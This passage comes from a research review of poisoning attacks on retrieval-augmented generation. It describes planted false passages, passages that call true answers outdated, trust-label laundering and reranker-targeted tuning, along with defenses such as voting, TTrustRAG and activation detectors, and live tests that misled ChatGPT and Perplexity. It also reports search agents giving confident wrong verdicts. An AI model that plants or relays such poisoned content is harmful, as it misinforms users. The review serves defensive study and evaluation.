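For each question, the system consults the most reliable sources that have relevant information, up to four. In a simulation with 1,000 sources, this gave 76.8% accuracy with about nine calls to the language model per question, while consulting all 1,000 gave 78.0%. The researchers also estimated the reliability of real speakers by checking their claims against Google News. One politician got 17.5%, and fact-checkers had rated 16.5% of that politician's claims true. The estimate was less accurate for an account that posts breaking news (66.0% against 73.8%), because fewer other sources had covered its claims.

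This works best where many independent sources discuss the same facts. Hwang and colleagues say that it is hard to apply to specialised topics and that a reliable source could suddenly spread falsehoods if its account were hacked. Because all sources start with equal weights, an attacker could also set up many sources that repeat the same falsehoods, win the first votes and gain weight from them. Even without a hack, a source with a weight of 7.1 would keep most of it after planting a single false claim.

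Any score based on a record also puts newcomers at a disadvantage. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* notes that honest new sources start with little history, while a compromised source can keep its high trust until enough evidence builds up against it. If the operator gives newcomers a low score, a correct answer that only a newcomer has may end up like the genuine evidence in the third row of the table. If the operator gives them a neutral score, an attacker can open a new account after every detection.

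Trust labels can be wrong even when every account is secure. Karunanidhi cites an argument by Yedidel Louck that an attacker can remove an untrusted label by having an assistant summarise the planted text, because the summary then looks like the assistant's own work. In a company, the same thing happens when an employee pastes a claim from a web page into the internal wiki. Insiders don't need this step. Xu and colleagues cite a test in which someone with valid signing credentials made a defense based only on provenance no better than no defense.

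### Separate indexes and reserved places

An operator could keep trusted and open documents in separate indexes to avoid mixing trust and similarity in one score. The system might take four passages from the trusted index and one from the open one. An attacker who floods the open index with ten passages around a question would then get one place instead of five, and a new honest source could still appear.

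Karunanidhi proposes a cap of this kind on the share of untrusted material but hasn't tested one. Its effect would depend heavily on its size. In the memory experiment, planted memories filled three of 15 places without any defense, so a cap of three would have changed nothing. A cap of one would have removed two of them, but a planted memory would probably have taken the one place allowed, since one ranked first for every question.

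Reducing the number of planted passages helps. With all the defenses of *TriShieldRAG* switched on, the attack succeeded for 13% of questions when one of the five retrieved passages was poison and 42% when two were. These figures come from one mix of language models, and a single passage worded like CorruptRAG's would succeed more often if the defenses didn't catch it. The cap also has drawbacks when only the open index covers a question. Four places would go to trusted passages that don't answer it, and the system couldn't give an answer that depends on two open documents.

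### What the operator has to record

None of these signals is available unless the operator started recording it before the attack.

| Signal | Records it needs |
|---|---|
| Demand | Each query, its time and the passages it retrieved, with some way to recognise automated queries |
| Recency | When each document entered the corpus and when its text last changed |
| Probation | Each document's approval status and deadline, in a store that the search checks before returning results |
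| Source weighting | A verified identity for each uploader or publisher, its type and any history of accuracy |
| Separate indexes | The trust level of each document, including the origin of copied or summarised text |

Query logs are the most sensitive of these signals because they show what each person asked. Source identity is the hardest to add later, since an operator who scraped a million pages without recording where they came from can't weight them by source.

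Good records also make poison easier to remove. Xu and colleagues store each passage's document, source, version and upload batch, along with the version of the embedding model and the larger document it came from. In their test, removal by source, by batch and by individual item each eliminated all the poison. Removal by source also took out about 83% of the honest documents, by batch about 43%, and by item none. But removal by item requires knowing exactly which passages are false. An operator who knows only that someone stole a publisher's password has to remove everything from that publisher. The operator must also keep a list of the removed passages, or restoring an old backup could bring the poison back.

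## What can later stages do once a falsehood has been retrieved?

When the operator has no useful records, or the planted passage came through a trusted account, the falsehood reaches the language model along with any honest passages the retriever found. The model can use more information than the retriever, which scores each passage alone. It reads several passages together, so it can detect that four give one answer and the fifth another. It can also draw on facts it learned in training. And because it processes the claims themselves, it can distinguish a hotel limit of €300 from one of €180, even if the two memos have almost the same embedding.

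These advantages help only if the model uses them, and without a defense it often doesn't.

### How models handle passages that disagree

Wu and colleagues tested how well planted passages compete with honest evidence in a fact-checking system. They used only claims that the system had judged "supported" or "refuted" from clean passages. They then planted one to five passages per claim and had the system retrieve ten passages in total. An attack succeeded only if it reversed the verdict, so a change to "not enough information" didn't count. For comparison, they also planted passages that simply commanded the system to give the wrong verdict.

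| Model | One planted command | One planted falsehood | Five planted falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6–18% | 21–48% | 59–82% |
| o1-mini | 14–24% | 40–55% | 59–66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31–50% | 43–58% | 73–85% |

The ranges cover four collections of claims. If the models only counted passages, one planted passage could never outweigh nine others. GPT-4o ignored most of the commands, but a single false passage misled it far more often.

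One reason is probably that few of the nine honest passages address the claim directly, while the planted one is written to do so. A planted passage can also explain the honest ones away. One disputed the claim that Leonardo DiCaprio starred in *The Wolf of Wall Street* by citing an invented Reuters report that another actor had performed every scene and the studio had laid DiCaprio's likeness over him. A cast list that names DiCaprio doesn't contradict that story.

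With five planted passages among ten, the attack in Wu and colleagues' tests succeeded on average 80% of the time on open-source models, 67% on reasoning models and 65% on commercial ones. These averages don't support their claim that models trained to reason step by step are more vulnerable than others. The models tested are no longer recent, and newer ones may weigh evidence better.

Searching more didn't help either. The researchers tested agents, which are language models that run their own searches, reword the question and search again. The attack's success rate against these agents rose from 37–65% to 88–94% as the number of planted passages grew. The researchers think the agents' goal of reaching an answer made them more likely to give a confident verdict when they should have withheld one.

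### Answering from each passage separately

A planted passage can explain away the genuine ones only if the model reads them together. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) therefore had the model answer the question once for each passage and then combined the answers. This way, a planted passage can change only the individual answer the model draws from it. Their system, RobustRAG, prompts the model to reply "I don't know" when a passage contains no relevant information.

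The simplest way to combine the answers is a vote. Suppose the system retrieves five passages, one of them planted.

| The four honest passages | Votes for the truth | Most votes a false answer can get | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four contain the answer | 4 | 1 | Truth wins |
| Two contain the answer, two don't | 2 | 1 | Truth wins |
| Two contain the answer, one contains an honest error, one has neither | 2 | 2 | Tie |
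| One contains the answer, three don't | 1 | 1 | Tie |

In the third row, the attacker gets a tie by repeating the honest error. If all ten retrieved passages are poison, as in Pathak and Sharma's attack, the falsehood wins 10 to 0.

RobustRAG comes with a guarantee, or certificate, based on this count. Let a be the number of honest votes for the leading answer, b the number for the runner-up and m the number of planted passages. The attacker can add at most m votes to the runner-up and can't remove any from the leader, so the leader is safe if

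a − b > m

The planted passages also push m honest ones out of the top-k, so a and b count only the k − m highest-ranked honest passages. If the condition holds and the leading answer is correct, no planted text can change the result, even if the attacker knows the defense in full.

Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG has two ways around this. One extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and has the model write a final answer from the frequent keywords alone. A keyword has to appear in at least

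min(0.2 × n, 3)

answers, where n is the number of passages that produced an answer. With ten answers, the threshold is two, so a name that only the planted passage mentions disappears. With five answers or fewer, the threshold falls to one or less and the planted name survives. The final call then receives both "Everest" and "Fuji", with no passages to help it choose.

The other method works while the model is writing. For each next word, RobustRAG adds up the probabilities that the model assigns when it reads each passage separately. One passage can add at most 1 to any word's total. If the unpoisoned passages give "Everest" a total of 6.2 and "K2" a total of 1.1, a single planted passage can shrink the lead from 5.1 to 4.1 but can't reverse it.

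Xiang and colleagues calculated how many of 100 questions per dataset had a certified correct answer, assuming one of ten passages was planted. With Mistral 7B, a small open model, the share was 71% for multiple-choice questions about recent news. For short free-text answers, it was 37% to 38% on the news questions and 26% to 29% on Natural Questions. With five of ten passages planted, the share was zero on the news questions.

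The certificate covers the worst possible passage, and a real attack usually does less damage. One passage from the PoisonedRAG attack of Zou and colleagues succeeded on 80% of the news questions without a defense and on 11% to 15% with RobustRAG. On Natural Questions, the rate fell from 37% to between 7% and 12%. Without an attack, the undefended system answered 69% of the news questions correctly, the keyword method 71%, and the word-by-word method 62%.

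### What the vote costs and when it fails

With ten passages, the keyword method calls the language model 11 times: once per passage and once for the final answer. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *TrustRAG* that it took 11 to 12 times as long as the undefended system. Xiang and colleagues measured a slowdown of 1.2 to 3.7 times across their two methods, because each call processes a single passage and the calls can run in parallel. The delay for the user therefore depends on the hardware, but the operator pays for the extra calls either way.

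Putting several passages into each call restores some of the lost accuracy but weakens the guarantee. With groups of three, the word-by-word method no longer lost any accuracy on the news questions without an attack. But ten passages then make only four groups, so one planted passage corrupts a quarter of the votes.

The number of honest passages that contain the answer is a harder limit. Xiang and colleagues say that the problem is solvable only if these passages outnumber the planted ones, since otherwise even a person couldn't find the answer from the passages alone. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that about 70% of retrieved passages don't directly contain the true answer. By that estimate, a system that retrieves ten passages gets about three useful ones, which can outvote two planted passages if no honest passage gives a wrong answer. A system that retrieves five gets one or two,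 so for many questions a single planted passage would tie the vote.

The vote also fails when no single passage answers the question. Someone who asks which of two film directors was born first needs a birth date from each director's page, but each isolated call receives only one page. Xiang and colleagues leave such questions to future work. In tests without an attack, Zhou and colleagues found that RobustRAG answered 54% of HotpotQA's questions, many of which need two articles. The undefended system answered 71% to 82%, depending on the model.

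Wu and colleagues tested a fact-checking defense that takes a verdict from each passage and follows the majority. It often raised the attack's success rate, particularly on scientific claims. This is probably because an honest passage about a scientific claim often supplies only part of the evidence, so on its own it gives a weak verdict or none, whereas each planted passage makes a complete case for the wrong verdict. Grouping passages that agree and scoring each group worked better but still let attacks through.

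Isolating the passages within a single call might take less computation. A language model normally uses attention, a mechanism that lets every word draw on all the words before it, so text in one passage can affect how the model processes the next. Sparse attention would skip some of these connections, for example those between different passages. Qian suggests this for future work but did not test it. It would remove the repeated calls, but the model would still draw on all the passages when it wrote the answer, so it wouldn't provide RobustRAG's guarantee.

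### Comparing passages with what the model learned

TrustRAG, the system that Zhou and colleagues built, adds another source of evidence: the model's own knowledge. It works in two stages.

The first stage looks for groups of similar passages, the method that Cheng's and Qazi's teams tested. It also checks how many words the passages in a group share, to avoid discarding clean ones. A lone planted passage has no other planted passage to match, so the researchers designed this stage to let it through, and it almost always did. Even without an attack, the stage discarded 12% to 33% of the clean passages, depending on the dataset and the embedding model.

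The second stage deals with what remains:

1. The model writes up to 50 words on the question from memory, or "I don't know" if it is unsure.
2. It reads this text together with the retrieved passages, drops those that are irrelevant or in conflict, and summarises the most consistent information.
3. It compares the summary with its own text, judges which is more reliable, and answers.

This takes three calls to the model and about twice the time of an undefended system. The table gives the results with Llama 3.1 8B when one of five passages was planted. Each cell shows the share of correct answers, then the share in which the attack succeeded. (The two can add up to more than 100%, presumably because some answers contained both.)

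| Dataset | Model alone, no passages | No defense | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 70% correct | 26% / 73% | 43% / 50% | 82% / 9% |
| MS MARCO | 75% correct | 28% / 70% | 45% / 47% | 83% / 11% |
| HotpotQA | 38% correct | 27% / 81% | 43% / 47% | 66% / 18% |

Most of the protection came from the second stage. The planted passages were also close to plain falsehoods, because Zhou and colleagues left out the copied question at the front. When they varied the passages' style and reasoning, attack success with Mistral's 12-billion-parameter model stayed between 1% and 9%.

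But the defense's accuracy hardly depended on what the retriever found. On Natural Questions, the defended system was right 82% of the time with either no planted passages or one, and 83% with five. This suggests that many answers came from the model's memory, which was enough to answer 70% of the questions correctly. GPT-4o was right 76% of the time with no passages, so retrieval plus the defense added only eight points on a clean corpus.

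The model's memory doesn't fully explain the defended system's accuracy. On HotpotQA, the model alone answered only 38% of the questions correctly, but the defended system answered 67% correctly with five planted passages. Some HotpotQA questions offer a choice between two things, so rejecting the attacker's answer may have left the right one.

### New, private and thinly covered topics

Xiang and colleagues leave the model's own knowledge out of their analysis because, they argue, nobody would need retrieval if that knowledge were reliable. Without passages, Llama 2 7B answered 2% of their free-text news questions correctly and Mistral 7B 8%. With ten retrieved passages and no attack, they answered 61% and 69%. The tests of TrustRAG above used well-known public datasets, so they don't show how the second stage performs when the model knows nothing about the question.

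The hotel booking memo is a case of this kind. The model has never seen the company's rules, so its text from memory should be "I don't know", which leaves only the passages as evidence. If the corpus holds both the genuine memo with the €180 limit and the planted one with €300, one passage supports each figure, and neither the vote nor the comparison can break the tie.

Older documents can make this worse. Suppose three pages still give last year's limit of €150. If told to prefer the most consistent passages, the system would choose €150 and drop the correct memo along with the planted one. RobustRAG's vote would also return €150, by three votes to one. Both defenses would stop the attack but still give the employee the wrong figure.

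The same difficulty arises for public facts that few sources cover. A rare drug interaction may appear in a single paper. The model may not have learned it, and no other passage can confirm it, so later stages have no basis for choosing the paper over a planted denial. If the model learned the older view that the drugs are safe together, that knowledge supports the denial.

Models sometimes resist a falsehood without any added defense. Qian found that about 18% of the attack's failures involved well-established constants such as the speed of light, where the model's knowledge overrode the planted passage. An attacker who wants to mislead people has less reason to target such facts, since many users know them too.

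### Reading the model's activations

An operator can also look for signs that an answer came from poison, without changing how the model answers. In *RevPRAG*, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) do this with activations, the numbers that each layer of a language model computes while it processes text. They record every layer's activations for the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer.

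A small neural network then learns to distinguish correct answers based on accurate passages from answers in which the model repeated the attacker's claim. It trains on groups of three examples, two of one kind and one of the other, and adjusts until the matching two lie closer together. The detector gives each new answer the label of the nearest of 100 labelled examples.

Across three datasets and five language models, the detector caught 97.0% to 99.9% of the poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1% to 7.0% of the correct ones. It did about as well when one of the five retrieved passages was planted, catching 97.0% to 98.9% of the poisoned answers on HotpotQA and wrongly flagging 2.2% to 4.9% of the correct ones. Each check takes about two milliseconds, far less than another call to the model.

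To prepare the detector, however, the operator has to attack its own system, collect answers that the attack changed and pair them with correct ones. A different model would need its own set of examples, and Tan and colleagues expect operators to build new ones as new attacks appear. The detector also needs the model's activations, which a company that rents a model over the internet normally can't see. It only flags an answer, so the system must still decide whether to withhold it, answer from memory or search again.

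The activation detector may respond to the style of the poison as much as to its falsehood. Tan and colleagues also ran a RoBERTa text classifier, which classifies the retrieved passages without using the answering model's activations. On HotpotQA with Llama 3 8B, it caught 95.6% of the poison with 1.8% false alarms, while the activation detector caught 97.3% with 1.7%. Since the text alone gives nearly the same result, the poison in this test probably had a recognisable style.

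The researchers tested one difference in style by putting spelling and grammar mistakes into half of the clean texts, and detection hardly changed. But they didn't alter the poison passages, so the test doesn't show what happens when an attacker imitates the clean texts.

The training examples raise another doubt, because the "correct" ones didn't single out accurate passages that contradict what the model had learned. A detector that flagged every such conflict would therefore have scored well, but in use it would flag true reports of recent changes. The hotel memo creates no conflict to detect, because it gives a number the model has never seen. Tan and colleagues didn't report tests on private facts. As with filters on a whole corpus, most alarms would be false if attacks are rare.

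### Several defenses against a fluent attack

Qian measured how far three combined defenses could reduce the success of the attack that edits a genuine top-ranked passage and adds a false sentence. The defenses were hybrid search (dense retrieval plus keywords), a reranker, and passage isolation, which follows RobustRAG in generating one answer per passage and taking a majority vote. The tests used Natural Questions, with one planted passage per question and GPT-4 as the judge.

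| Defense | Poison in the top ten | Judged ASR | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 57.5% | 1× |
| Hybrid search | 79.2% | 52.3% | – |
| Reranker | 73.2% | 46.8% | +120 ms |
| Hybrid search and reranker | 67.3% | 41.5% | +120 ms |
| Isolation, 5 passages | 84.6% | 38.2% | 5× |
| Isolation, 10 passages | 84.6% | 31.4% | 10× |
| All three, 5 passages | 67.3% | 25.6% | 6× |
| All three, 10 passages | 67.3% | 21.3% | 11× |

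Hybrid search alone lowered the success rate by about 5 points, and the reranker alone by about 11. Isolation with five passages lowered it the most, by 19 points, and still removed a further 16 when added to the other two layers. Going from five passages to ten in the full stack lowered the rate by only 4 more points and almost doubled the time, so five passages looks like the better choice for most systems.

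Larger rerankers pushed more of the poison passages out of the top ten. The smallest, with 22 million parameters, left poison there for 73.2% of questions, and one with 220 million left it there for 68.4%. The added delay grew from 120 to 340 milliseconds.

Qian then attacked the reranker directly by adding its score to the search objective. This raised the hit rate from 73.2% to 79.4% and the judged success rate from 46.8% to 51.2%. A similar attack on hybrid search and the reranker together recovered 4.3 points of hit rate and 2.6 points of judged success. Each passage took 42 to 51 minutes to write instead of 15, and the passages' perplexity rose only slightly.

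This recovery is modest, but the attacker used a reranker from the same family as the defender's, and a real attacker might not know which family that is. Larger rerankers didn't face an adaptive attack, and neither did the isolation step, which had contributed most. An obvious way to attack a vote is to plant more passages. Without defenses, three planted passages per question raised judged success from 57.5% to 69.2%, and if three of five retrieved passages were planted, they would have a majority.

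It is odd that isolation didn't stop more attacks, since one planted passage among ten should be outvoted whenever two genuine passages agree. The genuine passages may often have lacked the answer, and if the model guessed instead of abstaining, the votes would have scattered. The counting method may also have contributed, because Qian treats two answers as the same if their embeddings have a cosine above 0.85. Adeola's pairs of texts that differed in one fact averaged 0.99, so this method could count "the limit is €180" and "the limit is €300" as the same answer.

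The remaining 21.3% is also hard to interpret. It happens to equal the judged rate for edited passages without the false sentence, so some of what survives the strongest defense may be error by the judge. But that baseline came from a system without defenses, so it doesn't show that all of the 21.3% is error. In another undefended test, where the passage contained the claim but seldom reached the top ten, the judged rate was only 14.7%. Without a no-claim test under the full stack, the true effect of the defenses could be larger than the table suggests.

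Detectors that judge passages one at a time did poorly in the same experiments. GPT-4, used as a filter, caught 14.2% of these passages. A filter based on Mahalanobis distance caught 31.6%, although the same measure caught nearly all the poison in Xian and colleagues' medical tests.

### Has the problem been solved or only moved?

These defenses make some attacks much harder. A retriever ranks passages by relevance, and an attacker can make a single passage relevant with almost no effort. Voting depends on how many passages agree, so the attacker has to outnumber the passages that contain the correct answer. For a question that dozens of independent pages answer, this could take many planted passages, which filters that look for groups of passages have a better chance of catching. The model's memory is even harder to influence, because planting a passage in the corpus doesn't change what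 the model learned.

A claim can agree with the other retrieved passages or with the model's memory and still be false. A common error outvotes a single correction, and an outdated fact in the model's memory can lead it to reject a true update. When a new rule appears in only one internal memo, these checks do little to distinguish the memo from a single plausible forgery.

Later stages can report disagreement between retrieved documents, which a retriever cannot do. In the test of Microsoft's Copilot, this was enough to defeat the plain false sales report. An employee who sees both €180 and €300 can open the memos or call the finance department. Majority voting hides the disagreement because it returns only the winning answer.

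If a system reports every conflict, an attacker can keep it from giving a clear answer, which may be all the attacker wants. Zhou and colleagues tested such an attack, in which one planted document makes the model decline to answer. On Natural Questions, it succeeded on 20% to 23% of questions without a defense and on at most 2% with TrustRAG. But the model already knew the answers to most of those questions. On a private question where two memos conflict, it would have to choose one or admit that it can't. If it admits that, one forged memo has kept an employee from getting a direct answer.

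## Do laboratory success rates carry over to deployed systems?

Published success rates for the same poisoning attack can differ by a factor of two. When Zou and colleagues planted five passages per question, 97% of answers on Natural Questions matched the attacker's. Qian rebuilt the attack with one passage per question, had GPT-4 judge the answers, and got 48.2%. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, got 62% under a third set of conditions. (This is not the team that devised adversarial decoding. Five of its members also worked on CorruptRAG.)

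| Test | Passages per question | Language model | What counts as success | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 5 | PaLM 2 | The output contains the target answer | 97% |
| Zhang and colleagues | about 5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini judges that the output gives the target answer | 62% |
| Qian | 1 | Llama 2 7B | The output contains the target answer | 64.3% |
| Qian | 1 | Llama 2 7B | GPT-4 judges that the output endorses the target answer | 48.2% |

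Qian scored the same answers in two ways, so the counting method alone accounts for 16 points. An output such as "Some pages name Tim Cook, but the CEO of OpenAI is Sam Altman" contains the target answer, Tim Cook, so a string match counts it as a successful attack.

The rest of the gap is harder to attribute to particular causes, because Qian's test also used a different language model, a smaller corpus and probably a different version of the attack. Zhang and colleagues planted about as many passages as Zou's team and still measured a much lower success rate, which they attribute to the language model. Google has since withdrawn PaLM 2, so nobody can reproduce the 97% result exactly.

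### Choices that move the number

Some reported success rates include failures that the attacker didn't cause. *The RAG Paradox* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) counts an attack as successful when the system retrieves a poison passage and the correct answer is missing from the output. By this measure, the attack succeeded 81.8% of the time with GPT-4o and Contriever on Natural Questions. But the correct answer was missing from about half of the outputs even without an attack. The attack lowered accuracy from 49.5% to 16.6%, so it removed the correct answer from about a third of all outputs.

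The choice of target answer also matters. Qian used made-up answers, and Pathak and Sharma went further by using a meaningless code. A model is unlikely to produce such answers by chance, so an attack's effect should be easy to measure. Yet Qian's string match counted Zhong's gibberish as successful 51.2% of the time, even though the gibberish contains no answer to repeat. Either Qian's version of the attack must have differed from the original, or the model must often have produced the target answers unprompted.

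Poisoned passages face less competition in a small pool of candidates. Thornton found that combining keyword and vector search cut the success of gradient-tuned attacks from 38% to 0% on a corpus of 67,941 security posts. Attacks tuned for both kinds of search succeeded 20% to 44% of the time, but Thornton measured this on a sample of 2,000 posts, so the rate on the full corpus could be much lower. Yin and colleagues likewise ranked poisoned passages against only 50 clean ones per question.

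Most studies ask each question once. Qian also tested three rewordings of each question. The system endorsed the false answer every time for 38.9% of questions, compared with 57.5% for the original wording alone.

These studies are often criticized for testing old language models, and Qian tested only early ones (Llama 2, GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B). Newer models have not resisted much better so far. When Zhang and colleagues ran Zou's black-box attack against ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4, it succeeded 54% to 76% of the time. They single out Claude as markedly more resistant, which is mainly true of planted commands, which succeeded 65% of the time on Claude and 83% to 94% on the others. Zou's false claims succeeded 56% of the time on Claude, close to the 54% on GPT-4o.

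### Larger corpora and better-covered questions

Real corpora are often larger than the ones in these tests, and a larger corpus helps the defender a little. Qian planted one passage per question in corpora of different sizes.

| Corpus size | Poison in the top ten | Judged ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 86.4% | 59.8% |
| 361,000 | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| 1 million | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| 21 million | 74.2% | 41.5% |

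When the corpus grew 210-fold, the poison's hit rate fell by only 12 points, because most of the added passages were about other subjects and were not close matches for the same question. The attack's success rate fell by 18 points. If every success came from a retrieved poison passage, a poison passage in the top ten changed the answer 69% of the time in the smallest corpus and 56% of the time in the largest.

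Zhang and colleagues made a more targeted change by expanding five question sets with extra passages containing the correct answers, in a medium and a large version of each. They then ran 13 attacks with 100 target questions per attack type. The table gives results for Natural Questions and, in brackets, the average number of poison passages among the five retrieved. I calculated these averages from the published retrieval scores, assuming five planted passages per question.

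| Attack | Original corpus | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou's black-box attack | 62% (4.8) | 11% (2.4) | 3% (1.0) |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten as smooth prose | 88% (4.8) | 50% (2.0) | 20% (0.9) |
| Planted commands | 94% (4.6) | 16% (1.0) | 8% (0.4) |

In the original corpus, the retriever found only one correct passage for most questions, even without an attack. The medium expansion reduced Zou's poison to about half of the retrieved passages and cut its success rate to 11%. CorruptRAG held up best because each of its passages says the correct answer is outdated, which still works when correct passages are present. On MS MARCO, it succeeded for 44% of questions even after the large expansion.

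These results explain why a question that many pages answer is harder to poison than an obscure one. Suppose a planted passage has a similarity of 0.75 with the question and the system retrieves five passages. If only one honest passage scores above 0.70, the planted one ranks first or second, and the other three retrieved passages don't answer the question. If 30 honest pages answer it, with scores spread evenly from 0.70 to 0.85, about 20 of them outrank the planted passage, so the system doesn't retrieve it. Even if an attacker raises the planted passage's score enough for it to be retrieved, the other four passages contradict it.

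The model has probably also learned the answer to a well-covered question in training. Choi and colleagues tested this indirectly with medical exam questions, which GPT-4o answered correctly 83.7% of the time. Zou's passages filled all five retrieved places but lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. Choi's team designed an attack that disputes the correct answer, as CorruptRAG does, and it lowered accuracy to 42.5%. Knowledge from training therefore offers much less protection when the planted passage includes a reason to discard it.

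Zhang and colleagues suggest adding correct passages to the corpus as a simple defense. This works when independent sources already exist and the operator only has to index more of them. Otherwise the operator has to write the passages, which requires already knowing the answers.

Retrieving more passages, even 30 instead of five, did not help in the original corpus, because most of the additional ones were irrelevant. In the medium expansion, CorruptRAG succeeded more often as the system retrieved more passages.

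### What kind of documents are in the corpus?

Thornton compared the security posts with a corpus of Wikipedia articles. The attack plants a "sleeper" document that looks harmless and a "trigger" document that carries harmful instructions. It counts as successful if the retriever returns both for the target question but returns them for fewer than 30% of harmless questions.

On the security posts, the retriever returned both documents for 38% of 50 attacks, and only 6% met the full criterion. On a sample of the Wikipedia corpus, it returned both for all 25 attacks, but none succeeded, because it also returned the documents for 92% to 100% of the harmless questions. According to Thornton, words such as "bypass" are common in security posts but rare on Wikipedia, so in the Wikipedia sample any question that touches on security retrieves the poison.

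The 0% success rate for Wikipedia is a misleading measure of safety. The attack failed there only because it was too conspicuous, and the poison reached nearly every user who asked about anything related. Someone planting a falsehood does not need to keep it away from other questions, except to reduce the risk of detection.

Thornton also tested the attack on 156,777 documents from a network security vendor. Passages tuned for other corpora never succeeded, but passages tuned with the vendor's own embedding model ranked first or second in all three scenarios. Three scenarios show that the attack can work, but they are too few to estimate how often it would.

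### When attackers compete

Several attackers may target the same question. For example, rival companies may each want an assistant to recommend their own product. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated this with seven attack methods in *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. In each round they picked a question and between two and seven attackers, gave each attacker a different false answer, and recorded which one the system gave. They then repeated the round with the false answers swapped between attackers, so that no method benefited from an easier answer.

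| Attack | ASR alone | ASR against competitors |
|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87% | 58% |
| Zou, white-box | 84% | 12% |
| Zou, black-box | 74% | 8% |
| Adversarial decoding | 49% | 11% |
| Zhong's gibberish | 41% | 6% |

Some of this fall is unavoidable, since rivals who push different answers can't usually all win. If every group size were equally common, seven evenly matched methods would each win at most about 22% of the time. GASLITE did far better than that. Zou's black-box attack did far worse, mostly because competing passages pushed its own out of the results, lowering its retrieval score from 0.97 to 0.10.

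The researchers also estimated a strength θ for each method, so that method i beats method j with probability

P(i beats j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

GASLITE, which tunes its text against the retriever's weights, had a strength of 1.69, compared with −0.23 for Zou's black-box attack. This gives GASLITE an 87% chance of winning a direct contest between the two. A person who just writes a false page would probably also lose to an attacker who tunes text this way.

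Competition between attackers protects users less than the table suggests. All seven methods promote false answers, so users are still misinformed when one attacker loses to another.

### Defenses in the same benchmark

Zhang and colleagues tested seven defenses against all 13 attacks. The table shows the results for two of those attacks on the original Natural Questions corpus, where poison passages filled nearly all the retrieved places. Each cell gives the attack's success rate, then the share of correct answers.

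| Defense | Zou's black-box attack | CorruptRAG, smooth prose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% / 27% | 88% / 4% |
| Rewording the question | 62% / 25% | 83% / 4% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% / 27% | 89% / 4% |
| Vector-length filter | 61% / 27% | 89% / 4% |
| InstructRAG | 57% / 39% | 62% / 37% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% / 39% | 69% / 23% |
| RobustRAG | 31% / 43% | 26% / 46% |
| TrustRAG | 5% / 68% | 4% / 70% |

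InstructRAG and AstuteRAG, which both try to make the model handle unreliable passages better, greatly reduced attacks that aim to make the system refuse to answer but did little against false claims. TrustRAG was by far the best, but with almost no honest passages to read, it must have relied largely on what GPT-4o-mini already knew. RobustRAG's vote also had almost no honest passages to count, so its 31% result probably came partly from the model's memory too.

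Some system designs happened to protect against the attacks. In multi-turn conversations, the system rewrites each question using the earlier turns, which weakened the attacks because attackers had written the passages for the original wording. Systems that search only when the model needs help, such as FLARE, also resisted well. Agents that retrieve earlier solutions from a memory store remained highly vulnerable.

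### Planting pages for ChatGPT and Perplexity

Commercial assistants show their sources, and Choi and colleagues used this to attack them without access to the retriever. They asked questions, noted which pages the assistants cited, and had a language model work out what made those pages rank well. The model then wrote pages that presented a wrong answer as fact and the right one as outdated. The researchers published these pages on outside sites that accept user posts.

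They used only questions that both assistants had first answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%.

| Subject | ChatGPT: cited a planted page | ChatGPT: accuracy afterwards | Perplexity: cited a planted page | Perplexity: accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 75% | 40% | 100% | 30% |
| Rare species | 25% | 75% | 100% | 30% |
| Everyday questions | 10% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
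| Product reviews | 10% | 90% | 70% | 30% |

In one case, Perplexity had said that buyers of the Oura Ring, a health tracker, might be able to pay for it from tax-free US health accounts. After the researchers planted a page about an invented change in tax rules, Perplexity said the ring no longer qualified.

As in the laboratory, ChatGPT was most vulnerable on obscure subjects. Perplexity's answers about products, however, were as easy to change as its answers about invented people. Choi and colleagues think Perplexity relies more on recent and retrieved text.

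Assistants' answers vary from day to day, so some correct answers might have become wrong without any attack. But the fall in accuracy never exceeded the share of answers that cited a planted page, and in five of the eight comparisons the two were equal. Most of the fall therefore probably came from the planted pages. The samples were small, with ten questions each for the everyday and product categories, and both assistants have changed since 2025.

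### Invented subjects and real scams

A larger test used ten invented topics, including products, places and foods, that no genuine page covers. It is the replication in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), which appears to be the paper behind the Fudan test of the Cactus Gravity Protocol. The researchers published one post about each topic on Sohu, CSDN and YouTube, then asked ten assistants three questions per topic every day for a week.

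Of 2,100 answers, 680 (32.4%) cited a planted post and 604 (28.8%) repeated a planted detail. Planted material reached the answers for nine of the ten topics, in most cases by the second day. The tenth seems to have failed because the assistants misread its name. These rates are far below the laboratory's 97%, even though no genuine pages competed with the posts. A live assistant has to find a new page, index it and choose to search before the page can have any effect.

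The result may not hold equally well in every market. Sohu and CSDN are Chinese sites, and Search Engine Journal reported that most topics other than the made-up concept failed on the four English-language tools.

Journalists' demonstrations include no count of failed attempts, so they show what is possible but not how often it happens. Thomas Germain wrote his page about hot dogs in 20 minutes. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* pointed out that almost nobody searches for the subject, which made it easy to dominate. In his article, excerpted in SoylentNews' *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, Google said that its ranking systems keep results "99% spam-free" and that it was addressing attempts to game them. OpenAI said that it takes steps to disrupt covert efforts to influence its tools.

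Google later changed its spam policy to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, according to 24tv.ua's *AI-чатботи легко обманути*, a Ukrainian news report. Sites that break the rule can lose their ranking or disappear from search results. The report adds that researchers still succeeded with similar tricks after the change. Google can punish a site under the new rule only after noticing that the site's claims are false.

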